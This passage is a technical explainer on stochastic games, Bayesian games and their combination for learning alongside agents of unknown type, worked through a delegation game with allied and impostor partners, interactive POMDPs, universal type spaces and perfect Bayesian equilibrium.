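# Stochastic Games and Bayesian Games as Models of Learning Among Agents of Unknown Type

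## What are stochastic games and Bayesian games?

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is a mathematical model of several agents who act over time and whose actions help change the situation they face. A Bayesian game is a model of agents who each have some private information, called their type, when they choose. Both models come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and John Harsanyi introduced Bayesian games in 1967. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error alongside one another, adopted the stochastic game as their basic model in the 1990s. In the standard stochastic game, the players know which game they are playing. Harsanyi designed the Bayesian game for situations in which they don't, such as when an agent does not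 know what the others want or whether they are friendly to it.

### From one agent to several

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more. The agent's task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability of each action after each history the agent may have seen. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the average, over all chance events, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,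 where rₖ is the reward k steps ahead.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent stands in the middle cell of a three-cell corridor. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1, and no rewards follow. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of the middle cell, V, is the expected return from there under the best policy. A failed step leaves the agent with the same problem one step later, so V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. An equation like this, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it, is called a Bellman equation.

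A Markov decision process can include a second agent only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called this a "solipsistic view". Garrido-Merchán states that a learner among other agents faces a Markov decision process exactly when the others keep their policies fixed, and that the description fails once they are learning too. The transition probabilities that the learner is trying to estimate then shift as the others change their policies.

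### The stochastic game

The remedy is to give every agent its own actions and its own rewards. In the notation of Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, a stochastic game has six elements:

- a number n of players;
- a finite set S of states;
- for each player i, a set Aᵢ of actions;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the players take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s;
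- for each player i, a reward function rᵢ(s, a);
- a discount factor γ.

In each round, all players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Their joint action in that state determines each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state and γ = 0 is a one-shot game, such as a single throw of rock, paper, scissors. Turn-based games can also be modeled this way by giving each player only one available action when it is not their turn.

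Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied a zero-sum game, in which two players have exactly opposed interests. According to Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, this was the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley also assumed that play ends at some point with probability 1, an assumption that *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped. A discount factor γ has much the same effect as a chance of ending, since γ can be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move. Littman brought the model to machine learning four decades after Shapley, as Markov games, and at first regarded it as a generalisation of the Markov decision process. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he instead describes the Markov decision process as a restriction of Shapley's model, because Shapley's results date from 1953 and the Markov decision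 process from 1957.

### Equilibrium

Write π = (π₁, …, πₙ) for the policies of all players and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except player i. The value of state s to player i is

Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

This is the discounted return from before, except that it also depends on policies that player i does not control. Player i's best policy is therefore defined only once the other players' policies are specified. Game theory's standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. John Nash defined the concept in 1950 and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023, *An impossibility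 theorem in game dynamics*).

Optimal play in a stochastic game can require randomness, whereas a Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, an opponent can beat any predictable player every time, and the equilibrium is to play each move with probability 1/3. Littman showed how this matters in practice with a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that looks for a deterministic policy, and two with minimax-Q, a variant that plans against the worst the opponent could do and may randomise. After a million training steps each, he froze the policies and trained a new challenger to beat each one. The Q-learning policies had beaten a random opponent more than 99% of the time, but they won no games against their challengers. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0%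 and 37.5% of theirs. An optimal policy would break even in a fair game, so the minimax-Q policies had not fully converged.

A Nash equilibrium of a stochastic game may use policies that look back over the entire history. Many authors ask for something simpler and also stricter. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that depend only on the current state and from which no player gains by deviating, whatever the state in which play starts:

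Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every player i, every state s and every alternative policy π′ᵢ.

Comparing only policies that ignore the past loses nothing, because once the other players act on the state alone, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, where remembering the history cannot help. Shapley proved that such an equilibrium exists in two-player zero-sum games, and Deng and colleagues credit Fink with extending the result to any number of players and any rewards. The definition's condition must hold in every state, including states that play never reaches in equilibrium, so it excludes threats that a player would not carry out.

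### The delegation game

A small game with fixed numbers illustrates both the method and its limitations. In each round, a principal can do a task alone, in which case it and its partner both earn 0, or delegate the task to the partner, who then either complies or sabotages it. The partner is either an ally or an impostor. The game has N low-stakes rounds followed by one final high-stakes round. Neither player discounts later rewards (γ = 1), and the totals stay finite because the number of rounds is finite.

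| Round | Partner's action after delegation | Principal earns | An ally earns | An impostor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | complies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low stakes | sabotages | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| High stakes (final) | complies | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High stakes (final) | sabotages | −50 | −50 | 20 |

An ally always earns what the principal earns, so it never has a reason to sabotage a task it holds. An impostor earns more in any single round by sabotaging the task.

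This becomes a stochastic game if the state records the round and whether the partner has the task. Each round then has one state in which the principal chooses and another, reached only by delegation, in which the partner chooses. If both players know that the partner is an impostor, the game can be solved from the final round backward. Game theorists call this method backward induction, and Garrido-Merchán matches it to dynamic programming in reinforcement learning. In the final round, an impostor that holds the task earns 20 by sabotage and 10 by compliance, so it sabotages. The principal foresees a payoff of −50 from delegating, so it works alone and earns 0. Because the final round will go the same way whatever happens in the last low-stakes round, neither player has any future gain to protect in that earlier round. The impostor would sabotage for 2 rather than comply for 1, so the principal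 works alone for 0 rather than delegate for −1. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the principal never delegates and both players finish with 0.

If the impostor had complied throughout, each of them would have earned N + 10. The impostor would gladly promise to comply, but the promise is not credible, because in every state where the impostor could keep it, the impostor earns more by breaking it and cannot be punished in a later round.

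The game also shows why Nash equilibrium may be too weak a requirement. Suppose the partner is a known ally whose policy is to sabotage any task it receives, so the principal works alone in every round. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, though an absurd one, because neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Delegating would give the principal a loss instead of 0, and a change in the ally's policy would have no effect because the ally never receives a task. The equilibrium is not Markov perfect, because in the state where the ally holds the high-stakes task, it would earn 10 by complying and lose 50 by sabotaging the task. If the ally instead complies whenever it holds a task, the principal delegates every time and each player earns N + 10.

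So whether the principal should always delegate or never delegate depends on the partner's type. A principal who does not know the type faces two candidate stochastic games and cannot tell which one it is in, so it does not yet have a single game to solve.

### Not seeing the state and not knowing the game

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, distinguishes imperfect information from incomplete information. Players have imperfect information when they know the rules of the game but have not seen all the earlier moves, including chance moves. A poker player, for example, knows what every hand is worth but cannot see her opponent's. Players have incomplete information when they do not fully know the rules, which here include the other players' payoffs, available actions and knowledge. A bidder at an auction who does not know how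 much the painting is worth to her rivals has incomplete information even if she sees every bid.

Reinforcement learning has well-developed methods for handling imperfect information with a single agent. The agent does not see the state but receives observations that depend on it. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it by Bayes' rule. To do this, it multiplies the old probability of each state by the chance of the new observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, an object is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a sensor is right 85% of the time. After one reading of "left", the agent's belief that the object is in the left-hand room is 0.85. After a second reading of "left", it is 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. The agent can choose as well using this number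 as it could using the whole record of readings.

Incomplete information looks much harder to handle. In the delegation game, the principal sees every move but still does not know the partner's payoffs. Harsanyi thought research on such cases had made so little progress because they seem to lead to an infinite regress. What player 1 should do depends on what it believes about player 2's payoffs. It also depends on what it believes player 2 believes about player 1's payoffs, since that will influence player 2's behaviour, then on what it believes player 2 believes about player 1's own beliefs, and so on. If beliefs are represented by probabilities, each level after the first is a probability distribution over the distributions at the level below. Harsanyi acknowledged that mathematicians could make sense of such objects, but he expected any model built on them to be extremely cumbersome.

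### Harsanyi's opening lottery

Harsanyi modeled ignorance of a game's rules as ignorance of a chance move. Before anyone acts, a lottery assigns each player a type, which is everything the player privately knows that bears on the game, including its own payoffs and whatever it has learned about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the lottery's odds. Since the lottery is one of the rules, the players now know the rules completely, but they can't see which types it assigned to the others. This step, which economists call the Harsanyi transformation, replaces a game of incomplete information with one of complete but imperfect information, to which Nash equilibrium already applies.

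Harsanyi's example is a price war between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs. The game starts with four chance events. Events e₁ and e₂ determine each firm's costs and financial resources, while f₁ and f₂ determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Firm 1 observes e₁ and f₁, which together make up its type, firm 2 observes e₂ and f₂, and both know the joint distribution of all four. The firms still have beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on without end, but they no longer have to specify each level separately. Firm 1 can use its own type and the joint distribution to calculate the probability of each type of firm 2. Each of those types determines what firm 2 would believe about firm 1, and all higher levels can be derived in the same way.

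A Bayesian game consists of players 1 to n; for each player i, a set Aᵢ of actions, a set Tᵢ of types, and a payoff uᵢ(a, t) that may depend on everyone's actions a and everyone's types t = (t₁, …, tₙ); and a probability distribution p(t) over combinations of types, called the common prior. First, t is drawn from p, and each player i learns tᵢ. All players then choose their actions at once, and each player i receives uᵢ(a, t).

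The requirement that the prior be common is demanding. All players must start from the same p and know that they do, so any difference between their beliefs comes from a difference in what they have seen. Harsanyi called such beliefs consistent. He extended the theory to games that violate the assumption, and in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by `Bayesian' Players, Part III*, he showed that where a common prior exists, it is essentially unique. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* likens the assumption to chance having drawn the players from populations in which everyone knows the proportion of each type. This fits reasonably well when a principal hires from an agency where, by common knowledge, one worker in ten is an impostor. A partner of an entirely new kind comes from no such population, so the prior has to come from somewhere else.

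A policy in a Bayesian game gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every type the player might turn out to have. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of such policies from which no type of any player would gain by departing. In symbols, for every player i, every type tᵢ that can occur and every action aᵢ,

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(πᵢ(tᵢ), π₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t),

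where both sums run over all combinations t₋ᵢ of the other players' types, and p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) is the probability of such a combination given player i's own type, which Bayes' rule supplies from the common prior. The left side is what the player expects from following its policy and the right side what it expects from doing something else. Each player averages over the types it might be facing, and takes into account that different types will act differently.

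### Trusting a partner once

The high-stakes round of the delegation game, played once on its own, is a Bayesian game. The principal has only one type. The partner is an impostor with probability q and an ally with probability 1 − q, and both players know q. If the principal delegates, the ally complies, because it gets 10 for complying and −50 for sabotaging. The impostor sabotages, because it gets 20 for sabotaging and 10 for complying. The principal's expected payoff is therefore 10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q from delegating and 0 from working alone. It delegates if q is below 1/6, works alone if q is above 1/6, and is indifferent if q is exactly 1/6.

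With one impostor in ten, delegation is worth 4 to the principal. A principal who could see types would delegate only to allies and expect 9, so it loses 5 by not knowing them. With one impostor in five, delegation is worth −2, so the principal works alone even though four in five partners are allies. An honest ally then forgoes 10 because it cannot show its type. The threshold share of impostors is low because the loss from sabotage is five times the gain from compliance. In a single low-stakes round, where the gain and the loss are both 1, the threshold is 1/2.

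The absurd equilibrium in which an ally plans to sabotage a task that never comes is still an equilibrium here, for any q, because Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not require a player's planned response to a move to be rational if nobody makes that move. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a stricter concept for games with hidden types, adds this requirement.

Neither calculation handles the full game that the table describes, although together they use all its numbers. The stochastic game has all N + 1 rounds but no private types. The principal knows the partner's type from the start, so it has nothing to learn and an impostor can't conceal anything. In the Bayesian game, the partner has a private type, but the principal chooses only once, using a q that no earlier behavior could have changed. The impostor therefore has no chance to give up 1 in a low-stakes round in the hope of gaining 20 later.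 Modeling that choice requires a stochastic Bayesian game, which is a stochastic game whose players have private types.

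## How are the two joined to model learning among agents of unknown type?

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, joined the two models to describe a practical problem. They wanted an agent that could work with others without knowing in advance who they were or how they would behave, and without any earlier agreement about roles or signals. They call this ad hoc coordination, and their examples include rescue robots and trading software that have to deal with people. Their stochastic Bayesian game consists of:

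- a set S of states, with one initial state and some terminal states in which play stops;
- players 1 to n, each with a set Aᵢ of actions and a set Tᵢ of types;
- for each player i, a payoff function uᵢ(s, a, tᵢ), which depends on the state, the joint action and player i's own type;
- for each player i, a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | H, tᵢ), the probability that type tᵢ takes action aᵢ after the history H of all states and joint actions so far;
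- a transition function P(s′ | s, a);
- a type distribution p(t) over combinations of types t = (t₁, …, tₙ).

Each step of play begins in some state s. A combination of types is drawn from p, and each player learns only its own type. The players then act simultaneously, each choosing an action with the probabilities its policy assigns given its type and the history. Player i receives uᵢ(s, a, tᵢ), and the next state is drawn according to P. Every player sees all the states and actions, so only the types are hidden. The model reduces to a Bayesian game if the states are removed and to a stochastic game if the types are removed.

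Albrecht and Ramamoorthy control only one player, so their game includes the policies that an equilibrium analysis would solve for. The other players behave according to their types, and the controlled player has to do well against them. Unlike Harsanyi's players, it knows neither which types the others can have nor how likely each one is. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) report in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, citing a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that the early controversy over Bayesian games centred on the assumption that players know the true distribution of types.

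### Choices left to the modeller

Under the definition, chance draws types again at every step. Albrecht and colleagues call a type distribution pure if it gives one combination of types probability 1, so that each player keeps the same type throughout, and mixed otherwise. They regard the pure case as the normal one. A mixed distribution suits a player who switches between several simple ways of playing, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used one in experiments with human opponents. In Harsanyi's opening lottery, chance draws each player's type once and the player then keeps it. This amounts to a lottery between several games with pure distributions, with the common prior as its odds, and is itself neither pure nor mixed.

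This choice changes how the delegation game is played. Suppose that one partner in ten is an impostor and that chance redraws the type before every round. The partner's behavior in one round is then no evidence about the next, so the principal has nothing to learn, and an impostor sabotages because it has no reputation to protect. The principal still delegates, with an expected payoff of 0.8 in each low-stakes round and 4 in the final one, or 0.8N + 4 in total. If chance draws the type only once, each completed task may be evidence of the partner's type, so an impostor has a reason to care what the principal concludes from it.

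A modeller with several partners must also decide whether their types are independent. Suppose each of two partners is an impostor with probability 0.1, and the principal catches one of them sabotaging. If their types are independent, the probability that the other is an impostor stays at 0.1. If both always come from the same employer and share a type, it rises to 1. Independence lets the principal keep a separate belief about each partner and multiply these beliefs together. Albrecht and colleagues say this assumption is less restrictive than it looks, since players with independent types can still respond to one another's past actions. For correlated types, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, proposed a way of updating beliefs that can learn the correlation.

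The modeller must still decide what a type contains. Economists usually take it to fix a player's payoffs and information, and derive the player's behaviour from an equilibrium. This requires specifying little about each type, but it works only if the player is rational and the analyst knows which equilibrium it plays. Albrecht and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such assumptions about an unknown agent. They treat a type as a "blackbox" program that takes in the history and returns a probability for each action. Such a program can learn, change its habits or reason about the agent watching it. There are uncountably many such programs, because an action's probability can be any number between 0 and 1, so the modeller has to pick a finite or countable list. The list may come from experts, from an algorithm that generates candidates from the rules of the game, or from records of past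 behaviour.

In the delegation game, the impostor is a single payoff type, but many different programs could fit it. A hasty impostor sabotages every task it receives, while a patient one completes all the low-stakes tasks and sabotages the high-stakes one. Both are consistent with the same row of payoffs, but they call for very different treatment.

### The delegation game in this form

The delegation game keeps the payoffs and states it had as a stochastic game. Round k has two states, Dₖ, in which the principal decides, and Hₖ, in which the partner holds the task. Including a terminal state, there are 2N + 3 states in total. The new game adds only types, one for the principal and two for the partner. Chance draws the partner's type once, at the start, and the partner is an impostor with probability q.

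When the principal works alone in a round, it does not see how the partner would have handled the task. Delegating therefore yields an immediate payoff and may also yield evidence about the partner, and a good policy has to weigh both.

### A type is a hidden part of the state

Harsanyi's lottery works just as well when play extends over time, where it leads to a model that planning researchers already had, the partially observable stochastic game (POSG). A POSG is a stochastic game with a set of observations for each player and a function that gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the resulting state. Each player sees only its own observations, so its policy has to be a rule for acting on its own past observations and actions.

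A stochastic Bayesian game becomes a POSG when the state s is extended to (s, t₁, …, tₙ). Every player observes s and the latest joint action, and player i also observes tᵢ. Joint actions change s as before, and the type distribution determines the types. In the delegation game, one state is (H₃, impostor). The partner observes both parts, and the principal observes only H₃. Albrecht and colleagues credit this construction to an anonymous reviewer of their paper.

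A POSG in which all players receive the same reward is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Huh and Mohapatra (2023) note in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that it can be hard to define a separate reward for each member of a team but trivial to define one for the whole team. The basic model cannot represent an impostor, because no player gains when the team loses. Private information still matters, as a small example from Garrido-Merchán shows. A victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each receive a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If they score −2 for splitting up, they should follow their signals, for an expected score of 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32 × 2 = 5.36. If they score −20 for splitting up, following the signals yields −0.4, and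 they do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, for an expected score of 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, so whether the rescuers should follow them depends on the penalty for failing to coordinate.

### One learner and an unknown environment

With one player, the hidden type can only be a fact about the environment, such as which of several Markov decision processes the agent is in. The agent keeps a belief about that fact and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the belief is included in the state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning researchers developed this construction for agents that do not know their environment's dynamics. Garrido-Merchán observes that it is the Harsanyi transformation with a single player.

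An agent in such a process needs no separate instruction to explore. Garrido-Merchán demonstrates this with two slot machines, or arms, and three pulls. The first arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5. The second pays 1 with an unknown probability, and the agent initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the unknown arm pays on its next pull is 2/3 after one success, 1/3 after one failure, 3/4 after two successes, and 1/2 after one of each. The agent can use these probabilities to plan backward from the last pull.

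- With one pull left, it takes the better arm. This is worth 0.5 if it has never tried the unknown arm, 2/3 after a success on it, and 0.5 after a failure, when it returns to the known arm.
- With two pulls left and no evidence, starting with the unknown arm is worth ½(1 + 2/3) + ½(0 + 0.5) = 1.0833. Starting with the known arm is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.
- With three pulls left, the agent again compares the two arms. If it tries the unknown arm and succeeds, it should pull that arm again, and the two remaining pulls are worth 2/3 × (1 + 3/4) + 1/3 × (0 + 1/2) = 4/3. If it fails, it should switch to the known arm, and they are worth 1. Starting with the unknown arm is therefore worth ½(1 + 4/3) + ½(0 + 1) = 1.6667, against 0.5 + 1.0833 = 1.5833 for starting with the known arm.

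An agent earns 1.5 on average if it always pulls the known arm, always pulls the unknown arm, or follows any other plan that ignores the results along the way. The additional 1/6 is the value of information. The Bellman equation needs no bonus for curiosity to capture this value, because it already includes the effect of what the agent learns on its later choices.

The same calculation applies to the delegation game if the impostor is a fixed program. Suppose there is one low-stakes round, six in ten partners are impostors, and every impostor is hasty. Delegating the low-stakes task loses 0.2 on average, but the result reveals whether the partner is an ally or an impostor, so the principal can then delegate the high-stakes task only to allies. This plan is worth 0.4 × (1 + 10) + 0.6 × (−1 + 0) = 3.8, whereas a principal who never delegates earns 0. The trial is worthwhile as long as fewer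 than 11 in 12 partners are impostors.

Unlike a bandit's arm, a partner may know that it is being tested. If every impostor is patient, the principal earns 1 from the low-stakes task but learns nothing, so it should work alone in the final round. Garrido-Merchán therefore divides the value of information when other agents are present into the benefit of what an action reveals to the agent and the cost of what it reveals to others who can use it against the agent. This cost gives the agent a reason for concealment, which has no counterpart in single-agent problems.

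### When the partner reasons too

A lone agent can replace its history with a belief about the state, but this doesn't generally work with two agents, because what happens next depends on what the other agent will do, which depends on observations the first agent has never seen. Garrido-Merchán concludes that in a POSG no finite summary of an agent's history is sufficient in general. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy avoid much of the difficulty by letting every player see all states and actions, and by leaving any reasoning about others' beliefs inside the programs that serve as types.

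*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) presents the interactive POMDP, in which an agent keeps a belief about the physical state and about models of the other agent. Some of these models are simple, such as one in which the other agent acts at random. Others treat the other agent as rational, with its own preferences and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent. After each observation, the agent has to work out what the other probably did, what it probably saw, and how it would have revised its beliefs as a result. The framework rules out what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call direct "mind control", so an agent can change another's beliefs only by doing something the other can observe.

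In the main example, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. An agent can open a door or listen, which reduces its reward by 1. When it listens, a growl indicates the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door again. An agent that hears a door creak can therefore infer that the growls it heard earlier no longer indicate where the tiger is. An agent that treats the other agent as noise in the environment can't make this inference.

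To make the calculations finite, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off the reasoning at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. In the delegation game, a level-0 impostor assumes that its conduct does not affect future delegation, so it takes 2 rather than 1 at every opportunity, which makes it the hasty impostor. A level-1 principal expects this and trusts any partner that completes a single task. A level-2 impostor expects that trust and becomes the patient impostor, earning N + 20. A principal who attributes this reasoning to its partner learns nothing from the low-stakes rounds and relies on its prior, delegating the final task only if q is below 1/6. An agent at any level does well against the level below but may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

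The computation required grows exponentially with the level of nesting. With M models at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of Mˡ single-agent problems, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes two further difficulties that nesting makes worse. The space of possible beliefs can be infinite-dimensional, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

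| Model | What is hidden from a player | Whose reward counts | Are beliefs about beliefs modelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Bayesian game | The other players' types; states and actions are visible | Each player's own, which may depend on its type | Only inside the program that serves as a type |
| POSG | Any part of the state, and the others' observations | Each player's own | Not explicitly |
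| Dec-POMDP | The same as in a POSG | One reward shared by the whole team | Not explicitly |
| Interactive POMDP | The physical state, the other agent's actions, and its beliefs and preferences | The modelling agent's own; it uses the other's reward to predict the other's actions | Yes, to a chosen level |

### The hierarchy of beliefs

Cutting off the reasoning at some level is a practical compromise. Harsanyi's types were meant to make it unnecessary by encoding all the levels at once. The delegation game is too simple to show how, because the principal's belief is q and everybody knows it, so suppose that the principal runs a confidential background check. One partner in five is an impostor, and the check flags 60% of impostors and 10% of allies. A flagged partner is an impostor with probability 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6, and an unflagged one with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.72) = 0.1. If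 there is only the high-stakes round, the principal delegates only to unflagged partners, for an expected payoff of 4.

The partner doesn't see the result but can reason about it. An impostor assigns probability 0.6 to having been flagged, in which case the principal assigns probability 0.6 to its being an impostor. An ally assigns only probability 0.1 to having been flagged. A principal who has seen a flag therefore assigns probability 0.6 to facing a partner who is 60% sure of being under suspicion. Such beliefs about beliefs can be computed to any depth from one table of four probabilities, one for each combination of principal type (flag seen or not) and partner type (impostor or ally).

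The beliefs here follow from the table. *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* poses the harder, reverse question of whether every possible hierarchy of beliefs corresponds to a type in some such table, and whether a single space of types contains them all. If not, an analyst who picks a list of types may be excluding beliefs that the players could have.

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, answered yes to both. The construction, as *Data as Commodity* (2025) describes it, starts from the basic facts in doubt, X, such as the players' payoffs. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over X. A second-order belief is a joint distribution over X and the other players' first-order beliefs, and each higher level continues the pattern. The construction keeps only coherent hierarchies, in which a player's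 higher-order beliefs imply the same probabilities for X as its first-order belief, and in which the player expects others to be coherent too. In the limit, the set T of all such hierarchies satisfies

T ≅ Δ(X × Tⁿ⁻¹),

where Δ(·) stands for the set of probability distributions over what is in the brackets, and ≅ means that the two sides match one to one. A type is thus a belief about the basic facts and about everyone else's types. The circularity is harmless because T has already been built up level by level. No further level remains to be added, and T is the universal type space.

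The result removes Harsanyi's worry about infinite regress in principle, since types can represent every coherent hierarchy of beliefs. Mertens and Zamir also proved that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind. Their proof relied on topological assumptions, which Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, showed to be unnecessary. However, *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* reports that no universal space exists if beliefs must assign a probability to every set of possibilities and those probabilities need to add up only over finitely many events.

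Coherence constrains the levels of one player's beliefs, so it leaves open why different players should share a common prior. The universal space is also of no use for computation, according to *Data as Commodity*, because its second level already consists of distributions over a continuum. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add that there are uncountably many types but only countably many computable models, so no program can represent most of the space. Any agent built in practice works with a small selection of types, which its designer has to choose.

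### The prior as a training distribution

For a learning agent, the selection usually comes from training. Garrido-Merchán identifies the common prior with the distribution of partners the agent meets during training. Each episode draws a partner, the agent is not told which one, and training pushes the policy toward the highest average return over the draws. A network with memory can accumulate evidence about its partner during an episode and so approximate the belief that Bayes' rule would give.

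The mixture of partners therefore affects the learned policy even if no individual partner changes. Suppose a principal trains on the high-stakes round alone. If one partner in ten is an impostor, delegating returns 4 on average, and the principal learns to delegate. If three in ten are impostors, delegating returns −8, and the principal learns to work alone. Each type of partner behaves the same way in both training runs. A principal trained on the first mixture loses 8 per game on average when it meets the second, while one trained on the second forgoes 4 when it meets the first. Garrido-Merchán's example is a firm that must fight or accommodate a new entrant without knowing whether the entrant is strong. The firm accommodates if more than a third of entrants are strong and fights if fewer are, so weak entrants benefit from the presence of strong ones, much as impostors benefit when allies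 are common.

Self-play, in which an agent trains only with copies of itself, corresponds to a prior that gives all its probability to one partner. Garrido-Merchán shows how this can fail using a game in which two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run may settle on the first symbol and another on the second. Agents from the same run then score perfectly together, but agents from different runs score 0. Researchers in zero-shot coordination (cooperation with a partner the agent has never met) therefore train agents to do well on average over a range of plausible partners. One of their methods, other-play, widens the range by randomly relabelling the partner's symbols.

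Harsanyi's players all know the prior and know it to be correct, whereas a designer chooses the training distribution without knowing which partners the agent will meet later. A kind of partner missing from that distribution has a prior probability of 0, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of 0, whatever the partner does. In the example with one low-stakes round and six impostors in ten, a principal whose training included only allies and hasty impostors is convinced by one completed task that its partner is an ally. It expects to earn 3.8, but if the impostors it meets are all patient, it earns an average of 1 + 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 50 = −25.

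## What counts as a solution when types are hidden?

Suppose that one partner in ten is an impostor, and that the principal delegates every task until the partner sabotages one, then works alone from that point on. An impostor facing this policy completes every low-stakes task, because early sabotage would gain it 1 but forfeit the 20 it hopes to take in the final round. These policies, together with an ally that always complies, form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. However, the impostor behaves well only because the principal threatens to work alone, and the principal might be better off not carrying out that threat. Bayesian Nash equilibrium allows such threats, just as it allows the ally to plan to sabotage a task it never receives.

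Whether the threat is empty depends on what the principal would believe after a sabotage. If the principal were sure it faced an impostor, it would work alone and earn 0 rather than delegate and lose 50. If it thought the sabotage was an accident and still gave an impostor probability 0.1, delegating the final task would be worth 4, so it would not carry out the threat. Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not specify this belief, and Bayes' rule can't supply it because it divides by the probability of the observed move, which is 0 here.

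Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, trace the problem to Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which rules out only deviations that look profitable at the start of the game. When nothing is hidden, the usual fix is to require a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game after every history. When types are hidden, the remaining game is not well defined until the probabilities of the types at that point are specified.

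### Perfect Bayesian and sequential equilibrium

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium includes those probabilities. It is a pair (π, μ), where π contains all players' policies and μ gives each player a belief about what it can't see, after every history it might observe. The pair must satisfy two conditions, which Ouyang and colleagues define as follows.

- **Sequential rationality.** After every history h, including those that equilibrium play never reaches, each player's policy maximises its expected reward from then on, given μ and the other players' policies. In symbols, E[Rᵢ | h; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ, μ] ≥ E[Rᵢ | h; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ, μ] for every alternative π′ᵢ, where Rᵢ is player i's total reward from h onward.
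- **Consistency.** Beliefs follow Bayes' rule whenever the current belief and the policies give the observed move a positive probability. After a move with probability 0, the new belief can be any distribution that excludes what could not have happened under any policies.

In the delegation game, let q be the principal's current probability that the partner is an impostor. If an impostor completes a task with probability c and an ally with probability d, a completed task changes q to

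q′ = qc / (qc + (1 − q)d).

Authors differ on which histories Bayes' rule must apply to. The weakest version of the concept applies it only to histories that occur in equilibrium. Suppose the principal's policy is to work alone, but it delegates by mistake and the partner completes the task. Because the policy gives this history probability 0, the weakest version allows any belief about the partner's type, even if the two types complete tasks at different rates. The definition above avoids this by applying Bayes' rule afresh from each history.

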